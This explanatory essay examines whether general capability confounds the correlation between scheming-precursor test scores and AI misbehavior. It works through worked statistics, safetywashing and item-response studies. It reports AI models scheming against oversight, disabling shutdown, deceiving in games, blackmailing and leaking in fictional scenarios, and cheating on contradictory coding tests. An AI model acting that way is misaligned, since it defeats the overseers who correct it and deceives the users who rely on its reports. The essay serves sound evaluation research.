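# General capability as a confound between precursor scores and misaligned behavior

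## The objection and the terms it uses

In AI safety research, a precursor test measures an ability that an AI model would need in order to scheme, which means to secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. Such abilities include strategic reasoning and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in. Researchers hope that a model's result on such a test, its precursor score, will predict how it behaves as an agent, when it carries out long tasks with tools such as email and file systems. The natural evidence for this is a positive correlation, across models, between precursor scores and how often the models misbehave.

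The objection is that the correlation may come from general capability, the broad ability that makes a model good at most benchmarks. A more capable model will probably do better on a test of situational awareness, just as it does better on tests of chemistry or law. It may also misbehave more, for instance because it can carry out harmful plans that a weaker model would fail at. The two measurements would then be correlated across models even if situational awareness had nothing to do with the misbehavior.

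### Why researchers test precursors

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it will)

A developer who can show that P(can scheme) is close to zero has also shown that the whole product is close to zero, whatever the model's goals. Balesni and colleagues call this ability scheming reasoning. Given a goal and a strong incentive, the model must be able to recognize that someone with opposing goals has power over it through some form of oversight. It must also be able to find and act on a way around this, whether by playing along for the time being, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the other party's goals. They treat this ability as a prerequisite for every harm a scheming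 model could do.

Other lists of prerequisites partly overlap with this one. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists situational awareness, goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and a belief that doing well in training will bring the power to serve those goals. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists situational awareness, scheming reasoning and goal-directedness. Precursor tests mostly omit the prerequisites that concern a model's goals rather than its capabilities.

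Researchers test abilities as an indirect approach because scheming is so hard to test for directly. The best evidence would be a model caught scheming without anyone having arranged it, but *Scheming AIs* points out that such a model would be working against the people trying to catch it. Experimenters can instead give a model misaligned goals on purpose, but this doesn't show how often such goals arise by themselves. Direct testing also raises safety concerns. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and concluded that for the most dangerous properties, realistic tests may be impossible under responsible research practice.

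Precursor tests also take little work. In one test of evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell a test from real use), researchers add a question to the end of a transcript, asking the model whether the conversation came from an evaluation. To test scheming itself, Ruan and colleagues had to build 400 scenarios, each with a role, files, tools and a task, and a monitor to check every agent's reasoning and actions.

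If scheming requires an ability, a model without that ability cannot scheme, so a low precursor score is reassuring. But this appeal to prerequisites does not show which of two models that both have the ability is more likely to scheme. Similarly, forging a letter requires being able to write, but good handwriting does not identify forgers. To rank models by how likely they are to misbehave, researchers need evidence beyond the prerequisite argument, and the correlation between precursor scores and misbehavior has to provide it.

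### Ability and tendency

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from a Chimp* that scheming "is a claim about both propensity and capability". Propensity is the tendency to attempt an act, and capability is the ability to perform it. In their example, a model that takes steps to stop a researcher from shutting it down has the propensity, whether or not it knows the commands that would succeed. Another model might have the capability without the propensity, disabling the shutdown only when someone instructs it to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Capability in this sense is the ability to perform one kind of act, whereas general capability is the broad ability that shows up across benchmarks.

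The distinction also appears in regulation. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers assess the risk of losing control of their models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code directs them to examine propensities as well as capabilities.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard theory of test scores, the probability that a model succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success, but too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. A gambler, for example, will choose badly if too reckless or too timid. They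 therefore modeled success, up to a scaling factor, as the product of a rising curve and a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is now the propensity. Success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted behavior better than either did alone.

A precursor score usually counts correct answers, so it behaves like a measure of ability, where higher is always better. Misaligned behavior, or misbehavior for short, is harmful or deceptive action that a model takes against the intentions of its developers or users. Researchers usually measure it as the share of simulated agent tasks in which the model acts that way. This rate varies widely between models. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios and found a rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an average of 62.1% for Gemini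 3.1 Pro.

Such a rate mixes capability with propensity, as Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* acknowledges about the company's own tests. Apollo had intended the version with a strongly worded goal to measure capability alone, expecting the wording to override any propensity a model had. It later concluded that a model with a scheming rate of 0.7 is not clearly more capable of scheming than one with a rate of 0.3, because a difference in propensity could explain the whole gap. Ruan and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying the instructions. They test propensity without giving the model a long-term goal or strategic hint, and add these to test capability.

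If a misbehavior rate depends partly on a model's ability to misbehave, greater general capability could raise the rate without changing what the model tends to attempt.

### Correlation and common causes

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For each model, take the distance of its precursor score from the average score and multiply it by the distance of its misbehavior rate from the average rate. Add up the products, then divide by a quantity that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

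r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks. It measures whether models with higher scores tend to have higher rates, regardless of how much higher, and a single extreme model distorts it less.

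Neither number contains any information about causes. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Age is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two measured things correlate even if neither affects the other.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, report a correlation of the disputed kind. They had models play simple two-player games in which a model chose between two options and sent the other player a message about its choice, without being told to lie. For each model, they measured how much more often it misstated its choice when a lie could pay than when it could not, and compared this increase with the model's score on two reasoning tests. Over 17 models, four of the six Spearman correlations were significant by their account, ranging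 from 0.53 to 0.59. (They print a p-value of 0.12 for the 0.59, which would not be significant, but this looks like a misprint because with 17 models it should be about 0.01.) They describe the evidence as only correlational, noting that models built for reasoning usually get more training of every sort. Reasoning is a plausible precursor of deception, but it is also a large part of general capability, and the correlation alone cannot separate the two.

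### Six invented models

A small example with made-up numbers shows how large a correlation a confounder can produce. The example has three models that are weak in general capability and three that are strong.

| Model | General capability | Precursor score | Misbehavior rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | weak | 20 | 5 |
| B | weak | 30 | 10 |
| C | weak | 40 | 5 |
| D | strong | 60 | 25 |
| E | strong | 70 | 30 |
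| F | strong | 80 | 25 |

The average score is 50 and the average rate is 16.7. The products of the distances from these averages sum to 1,200. The squared distances sum to 2,800 for the scores and 633.3 for the rates. The Pearson correlation, r, is therefore 1,200 / √(2,800 × 633.3), or about 0.90. The Spearman correlation is about 0.79, and the result would look strong on a scatter plot.

Within each group the correlation is exactly zero. Model C scores twice as high as model A but misbehaves at the same rate. Models D and F also misbehave at the same rate, though their scores differ by 20 points. All of the 1,200 comes from the gap between the groups. On average, the strong models score 40 points higher on the precursor test and misbehave 20 percentage points more often. Someone who already knew which models were strong would learn nothing more about misbehavior from the precursor scores.

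The overall correlation is also a poor guide to the correlation within each group. With the scores unchanged, reordering the rates within each group to 5, 5, 10 for the weak models and 25, 25, 30 for the strong ones raises the overall correlation only slightly, to 0.98, but raises the within-group correlation from zero to 0.87. Reversing that order, to 10, 5, 5 and 30, 25, 25, makes the within-group correlation −0.87, so higher scores go with *less* misbehavior inside each group, yet the overall correlation is still 0.83.

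### The argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Precursor scores rise with general capability.
2. Misbehavior rises with general capability too.
3. General capability is a common cause of both.
4. Among models of equal general capability, little association between precursor score and misbehavior remains.

Therefore the correlation across models is no evidence that the precursor has anything to do with misbehavior.

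Much of the worry comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, so a developer could present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The objection extends this concern to precursor tests. But each of its premises is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true.

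Whether a score rises with capability can depend on how the test is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, accuracy with safe and unsafe records weighted equally had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores. The benchmark tests risk recognition, not a scheming precursor, but a precursor test could be just as sensitive to its scoring rule.

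The link between misbehavior and capability is no more certain. Wang and colleagues also correlated a capability score, here the average of two knowledge tests, with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation across 21 models was −0.44, so more capable models tended to misbehave more. It weakened to −0.16 in an enlarged set of 40, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the change may be due to chance. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work through the command line, found that capability was only weakly related to whether agents kept to the task their user had set.

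Even if precursor scores and misaligned behavior both rise with capability, capability need not be the common cause that the objection requires. It might raise situational awareness, which in turn raises misbehavior, and then situational awareness, the precursor, would be part of the mechanism. Or some feature of training might explain the pattern. Taylor and Bergen found no orderly relation between size and deception in the Gemma 3 models, which share most of their training recipe and differ mainly in size. They suspect that details of training matter more than scale.

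Researchers usually use a partial correlation to check the claim that little association remains at equal capability. This method removes from each variable the part that capability predicts. Some associations remain after this adjustment. Wang and colleagues found that, across 19 models, refusing or failing at harmful agent tasks still correlated at 0.72 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result is unsurprising and does not vindicate any precursor.

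The objection depends most on this last premise. If capability separates the weak models from the strong among the six invented ones, the first three premises hold in all three arrangements of the rates, including the one where precursor scores closely track misbehavior within each group. A critic who shows only that both measurements follow capability has cast doubt on the correlation, but has not shown that precursor scores predict nothing at equal capability. The conclusion is also about evidence, not mechanism. If every model in a set already had enough situational awareness to scheme, differences in their scores might predict nothing at equal capability, even though none of the models could scheme without that awareness.

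## General capability as one score, and the safety benchmarks that follow it

Researchers need a measure of general capability to check whether precursor scores and misbehavior both follow it. A single benchmark is a poor choice because a model can be good at mathematics and bad at law, so researchers usually combine many benchmark results into one capability score. A common method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most across models.

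### Building the score

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely the models' scores vary, so the first step is to standardize each column by subtracting its average from every entry and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. A score of 1 then means that a model is one standard deviation above the average model on that benchmark.

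A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its standardized results, z₁ to z_b, on the b benchmarks:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_b z_b

Principal component analysis gives each benchmark a weight, the same for every model, and chooses the weights that spread the models' weighted sums as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more spread. The chosen weights are called the first principal component, and calculating a model's weighted sum is called projecting its scores onto that component. A benchmark that rises and falls with most of the others gets a large weight, and one unrelated to the rest gets a weight near zero.

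Here is an invented example with four models and two benchmarks. With only two positively correlated benchmarks, the weights are always equal, at 1/√2 (about 0.71) each.

| Model | Math | Law | Math, standardized | Law, standardized | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 50 | −1.34 | −1.07 | −1.70 |
| Q | 40 | 60 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| R | 60 | 55 | 0.45 | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| S | 80 | 75 | 1.34 | 1.60 | 2.08 |

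Model R scores 20 points higher than model Q in math and 5 points lower in law, but their overall scores are nearly equal. Law scores vary less in this set, so each point in law counts for more.

The method also shows how much a single score leaves out. If all b benchmarks correlate with one another at the same value c, the first component accounts for a share of the total variance equal to

(1 + (b − 1)c) / b

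In the example, c is 0.84 and the share is 92%. The capability score leaves out the other 8%, which comes from some models being better at math than at law, or the reverse.

### Evidence for one dominant factor

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues built their capability scores from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and general knowledge. They analyzed 27 base models, which have had only initial training on large amounts of text, separately from 26 chat models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. If the benchmark scores were pure noise, it would account for only about a fifth of the variance among 26 models.

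Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for the chat models. With b = 12, the formula gives a share of 70%, which matches the chat figure. So a dominant component means that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others. Scores in their published sample of chat models range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. If the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score √12, or about 3.5.

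Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found the same pattern in newer data. They applied factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Factor analysis assumes that each result is partly due to hidden common factors and partly specific to the benchmark. A comparison with random data supported keeping one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark's loading (its correlation with the factor) was above 0.76.

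Different kinds of capability are also hard to tell apart. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, which is not what we would expect if reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities.

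### What the factor might be

A dominant factor shows that benchmark results move together, but not why. Psychologists have long treated a similar pattern in people's test results as a sign of general intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that for language models the dominant factor mostly stands in for size, because size strongly predicts performance. Researchers can look up a language model's parameter count, but people have no equivalent measure. Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities and measurement error influence benchmark results. It described results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

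Ren and colleagues estimated each model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). Among base models, this estimate had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the capability score, so ranking these models by compute alone would give almost the same order as ranking them by the 12 benchmarks.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 leaderboard models. A single general factor predicted individual answers fairly well, assigning a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one 90% of the time. A bifactor structure, in which each answer depends on a general factor and an uncorrelated factor specific to its benchmark, reached 95%. Model size accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in scores, and gains from size on one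 benchmark could come with losses on another.

These doubts affect how to read a capability score, but they don't remove the confounding. If the score measures size, then size (or compute, or whatever else grows with it) could be the common cause of high precursor scores and high misbehavior rates. The bifactor structure also suggests how a precursor could avoid this objection. Its score would have a general part and a specific part, and misbehavior would have to correlate with the specific part. Separating the two requires a good measure of capability, because a poor one would leave some of the general part mixed in with the specific part.

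### The safetywashing analysis

Ren and colleagues studied safety benchmarks, not scheming precursors. They ran the models on each benchmark, rescored the results where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the models' scores on each benchmark and their capability scores.

They print correlations as percentages, so that MT-Bench's 0.787 appears as 78.7%. A selection of the results for chat models, as decimals:

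| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversations of several turns | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.284 |
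| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues compare these correlations with the 0.815 correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are almost interchangeable with a capability benchmark. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability.

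It was hard to guess in advance whether a safety benchmark would correlate strongly with capability. Tests of resistance to adversarial inputs differed widely. ANLI, a language test made of questions that had fooled earlier models, correlated with capability at 0.815, while resistance to jailbreaks correlated weakly or negatively. Results also differed within BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The correlation was −0.373 on its ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't settle the answer and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype, and 0.768 on questions where the text does settle it.

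Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference may be whether a benchmark measures knowledge or propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize moral considerations, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with general capability, which is sensible given how poorly other intuitions did.

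The scoring rule alone can decide the matter. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead compares each level of confidence with the share of right answers at that level. On a test of general knowledge, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955 across chat models, and RMS calibration error at only 0.201. (These are correlations with accuracy on the same test, and not with the capability score.)

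The reason is that the Brier score is a sum of two terms:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of right answers at a given level of confidence. The second term has nothing to do with calibration and shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model always reports 99% and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model scores better because it is more accurate. The Brier score is therefore misleading when researchers use it to compare different models. Ren and colleagues note that it can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy changes little.

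### Negative correlations

*Safetywashing* treats correlations below 0.40 as low. It places both MACHIAVELLI (−0.499) and the sycophancy test (−0.668) in this group, though it also reports that sycophancy gets worse as capability rises. The grouping makes sense for the paper's purpose, because a developer can't present a larger model as safer on a test where larger models do worse.

Capability can be a confounder whether its correlation with a safety benchmark is positive or negative. Because the benchmarks give higher scores for safer behavior, a negative correlation means that misbehavior rises with capability, which is the second premise of the objection. So confounding is a serious possibility for some of the benchmarks that the paper clears of safetywashing.

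If a precursor score correlates with capability at a, a kind of misbehavior correlates with capability at m, and nothing else connects the two, then the expected correlation between the score and the misbehavior is a × m. This rule is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman ones. With a = 0.8 and the sycophancy figure of 0.668 as m, the result is 0.53. The smallest significant correlation Taylor and Bergen found between reasoning scores and deception was also 0.53. If more capable models had been less sycophantic to the same degree, the result would have been −0.53, and the precursor would have appeared to protect against sycophancy.

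Desai and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the sign of the correlation when they ask which concept a benchmark is closest to, so a strong negative correlation counts as a strong relation.

### Whether the correlations describe the benchmark

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability depends on which models are tested as well as on the benchmark. When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented the findings on the forum LessWrong, in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader called shash42 objected that the findings reflected how AI had developed up to then and showed little about the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training. Scores on a safety benchmark could then correlate with capability because developers improved both at once. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best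 models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could even lower a benchmark's correlation on purpose by choosing which models to include.

In a reply in the comments, adamk largely agreed, and cautioned against reading the correlations as intrinsic or causal. They depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and may not hold for later models or new safety techniques. adamk sees them as a practical starting point for finding which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thinks they make most sense among models with similar training, or even within one family. The post notes that TruthfulQA had appeared to correlate less with scale among weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy.

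This objection seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it applies to precursors too.

Release date could be a common cause alongside capability. If newer models score higher on situational awareness and have also had more training against misbehavior, precursor scores and misbehavior could correlate negatively even if neither affected the other.

The blog post's other critic, nostalgebraist, asked about slope. *Safetywashing* warns about benchmarks with both a high correlation and a high slope, but hardly explains the second condition. The two are closely related:

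slope = r × (standard deviation of benchmark scores) / (standard deviation of capability scores)

Once the correlation r is known, the slope adds only information about how widely the benchmark scores vary. If one benchmark rises from 50 to 52 across a set of models and another rises from 20 to 80, both can have a Spearman correlation of 1 with capability, but only the second would let a developer advertise a large gain. nostalgebraist suggested either reporting the variation directly or using the slope alone. adamk agreed that variance was the more natural way to put it, and said the paper had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks.

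A misbehavior rate that rises steadily from 1% to 2% as models improve can also correlate perfectly with a precursor score, even though the difference would matter little in practice.

### Why a low correlation is not enough

*Safetywashing* warns that a low correlation with capability does not indicate how good a benchmark is. A useless test that assigned scores at random would also have no correlation with capability.

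A real benchmark can have a low correlation just because nearly every model passes it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests from a widely used safety leaderboard. On three of them the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the 81 models, with a pass rate of 0.67.

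A benchmark's total score may also barely change with capability because the benchmark measures several things at once, and some may rise with capability while others fall. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which HarmBench questions each model passed. They hid a fifth of the responses, predicted them from the rest, and measured the error with log-loss, where lower is better. The best statistical model with one dimension had a log-loss of 0.322. One with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text had a log-loss of 0.258.

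Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. A developer can't use low correlation with capability to decide which of these benchmarks to believe, or whether a benchmark covers the right risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% evaluate only risks that were already known and defined.

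### Looking at individual questions

More recent studies work with individual questions instead of overall benchmark scores. They use item response theory, the standard theory of test scores described earlier. A multidimensional version gives each model several abilities, and gives each question a separate weight for each ability:

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each, and d measures how easy the question is.

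Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit research institute, applied this approach to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety, but the method received no information about which were which. It found two main dimensions, one matching general reasoning and the other safety. Some of the correlations between benchmark scores and these dimensions were:

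| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| XSTest (refusing harmful but not harmless requests) | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| WMDP (lacking dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety dimension is reversed, so −0.90 indicates a close match with safety. The direction of such a dimension is arbitrary but must be consistent.

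The BBQ result agrees with two other studies. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues had earlier found a high correlation with capability on the questions whose answer is in the text. One of Ai2's examples shows why. A question about whether a grandfather or a grandson was struggling to book a taxi with an app tests for age bias, but a model also has to keep track of who did what.

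Most refusal benchmarks, by contrast, correlated only weakly with reasoning. This is good evidence that refusal behavior, at least, can vary separately from general capability. The results also bear on shash42's objection. In the 2024 data, resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.314. In Ai2's data, a similar jailbreak test correlated with reasoning at 0.20. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tests, the models and the type of correlation all differ, but one would expect the sign to change if developers had since given their more capable models better safety training.

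Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, compared with 70% or more for capability benchmarks. Three factors, which the researchers called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

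Some of the benchmarks were even negatively correlated with each other. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did worse on a benchmark that penalizes unnecessary refusals. Averaging all eight benchmarks would partly cancel out these opposing scores.

The evidence that one factor is too few is stronger than the evidence for three, since some of the statistical criteria favored two. The eight benchmarks also include no capability benchmark, so the study can't show whether one of the factors is general capability. Truthfulness is the most likely candidate, because it rests partly on TruthfulQA, which correlated with capability at 0.812 in Ren and colleagues' data.

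Both studies borrow their methods from human testing, where thousands of people may take the same exam. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from those conditions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into this problem when they split their models in half and picked the 25 HarmBench questions that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 38% of their apparent power to separate models. A statistical correction raised this to 76%.

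The studies also cover different generations of models. The 2024 analysis includes Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, and all of Ai2's models came out by March 2025. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' set is more recent, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 and Grok 4.3, but it has few of the largest proprietary models. For example, it includes only mini and nano versions from OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

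### What carries over to precursors

Ren and colleagues proposed a test that counts a high correlation with capability against a safety benchmark, because the benchmark is supposed to measure something else. This test does not transfer directly to scheming precursors, because they are abilities. Recognizing oversight or planning several steps ahead draws on the same knowledge and reasoning as many ordinary benchmarks. A precursor test that had no correlation with general capability would be more surprising than one with a strong correlation, and might simply be noisy.

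Models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rises steeply with capability because more capable models know more about biology, so the correlation is no reason to doubt that the questions test dangerous knowledge. adamk and colleagues make a related distinction between benchmarks that researchers try to improve on and diagnostic ones, which show whether a model has reached some threshold of capability, and they say their analysis doesn't cover the diagnostic kind. Precursor tests are mostly diagnostic, because developers use them to find out whether a model can scheme, and a high score is a warning rather than an achievement.

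The test's format may also account for part of the correlation. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept did. A multiple-choice test of situational awareness could therefore correlate more strongly with a capability score built from multiple-choice benchmarks than situational awareness itself does.

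A set of ability tests can track general capability overall even if one test in it measures something else. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of tests adapted from human neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a visual pattern puzzle, correlated with that average at only 0.09. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract reasoning. The 0.87 is weak evidence because it comes from only six models, and since both tests measure ability, it doesn't show that an ability score can predict misbehavior.

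A high correlation with capability limits how much a precursor score can add to a capability score. The share of the precursor score's variance that capability does not predict is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8 this is 36%, and at 0.95 it is about 10%, some of which will be measurement noise. To be useful for ranking models, a precursor test has to predict misbehavior from that remainder.

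## Whether precursor scores and misbehavior both rise with capability

General capability can produce a correlation between precursor scores and misbehavior only among models where capability is related to both. There is little evidence on precursor scores, but most of it shows them rising with capability. There is far more evidence on whether misbehavior rises with capability, but it conflicts.

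### Precursor scores

The most direct evidence is a moderate correlation between models' scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset and their scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Laine and colleagues published the dataset, a set of questions, in 2024. They divide situational awareness into knowing facts about oneself, drawing inferences about one's circumstances, and acting on both. Uuk and colleagues, whose review covers models up to mid-2025, think the correlation raises doubts about whether the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. However, a moderate correlation also leaves much of the variance in the scores unexplained (64% if the correlation were 0.6, for example).

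Memorization could also make scores rise with capability, even if the models were no better at working out their situation. Larger models generally memorize more, and a model may recognize a public benchmark because it saw the questions in training, or describe its own behavior in phrases it has learned. According to Uuk and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues (2025) designed their tests to control for memorization, and the leading models of the time failed them. But *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of research on deception, reports from the same study that the abilities tested were improving rapidly between model generations, so these tests may well separate strong models from weak ones by now.

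For strategic reasoning, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses Hagendorff's finding that newer models did much better than older ones at tracking another person's false belief and at deceiving someone. The prompts supplied the goal and the facts about who believed what, so a model only had to reason from them. The paper expects this ability to grow with model size and training data, and points out that such growth is not evidence of a deceptive goal arising within the model.

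Two benchmarks of agent behavior provide rough measures of awareness in newer models. In *AM-Bench*, an AI judge checked whether each agent's written reasoning showed awareness of a threat to the agent and of an opportunity to misbehave, recognized that misbehaving would be wrong, and justified the agent's choice. The two smallest OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, did worst on these questions. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge records of their own earlier misconduct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b recognized 89.7% of its violations as unethical, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b recognized 60.9%. The larger of two Qwen models recognized 95.7%, and the smaller 71.4%. Across developers, recognition did not rise as consistently with capability. GPT-5.5 recognized 82.4%, fewer than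 several less capable models, and the researchers attribute the differences more to training than to capability.

The objection's first premise is therefore probably true of most precursor tests, but the strength of the relation is uncertain, especially for current models.

### Two opposite effects of capability on misbehavior

In many agent tests, a model has a reason to misbehave only if it can't finish the task honestly. The rate of successful misbehavior is then roughly

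misbehavior rate = (1 − s) × h × c

where s is the probability that the model completes the task honestly, h is the probability that it tries to cheat if it can't, and c is the probability that the attempt works. Only h is a propensity. Greater capability raises both s and c, and these have opposite effects on the rate. In this invented example, all three models have the same propensity.

| Model | Honest success, s | Tries to cheat if stuck, h | Cheating works, c | Misbehavior rate |
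|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 17.5% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |

Misbehavior would rise with capability in a study of the first two models and fall in a study of the last two. The formula is a simplification, because models can also misbehave when an honest solution is available, but it helps explain why results differ between studies.

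### When there is no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automated tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, either by altering one expected result or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. Agents were told to prioritize the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Of the eight models tested, all available in 2025, the more capable ones generally cheated more. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing bugs in real software, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time when tests conflicted and 76% when a single expected result was wrong. The trend did not hold among Anthropic's models, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

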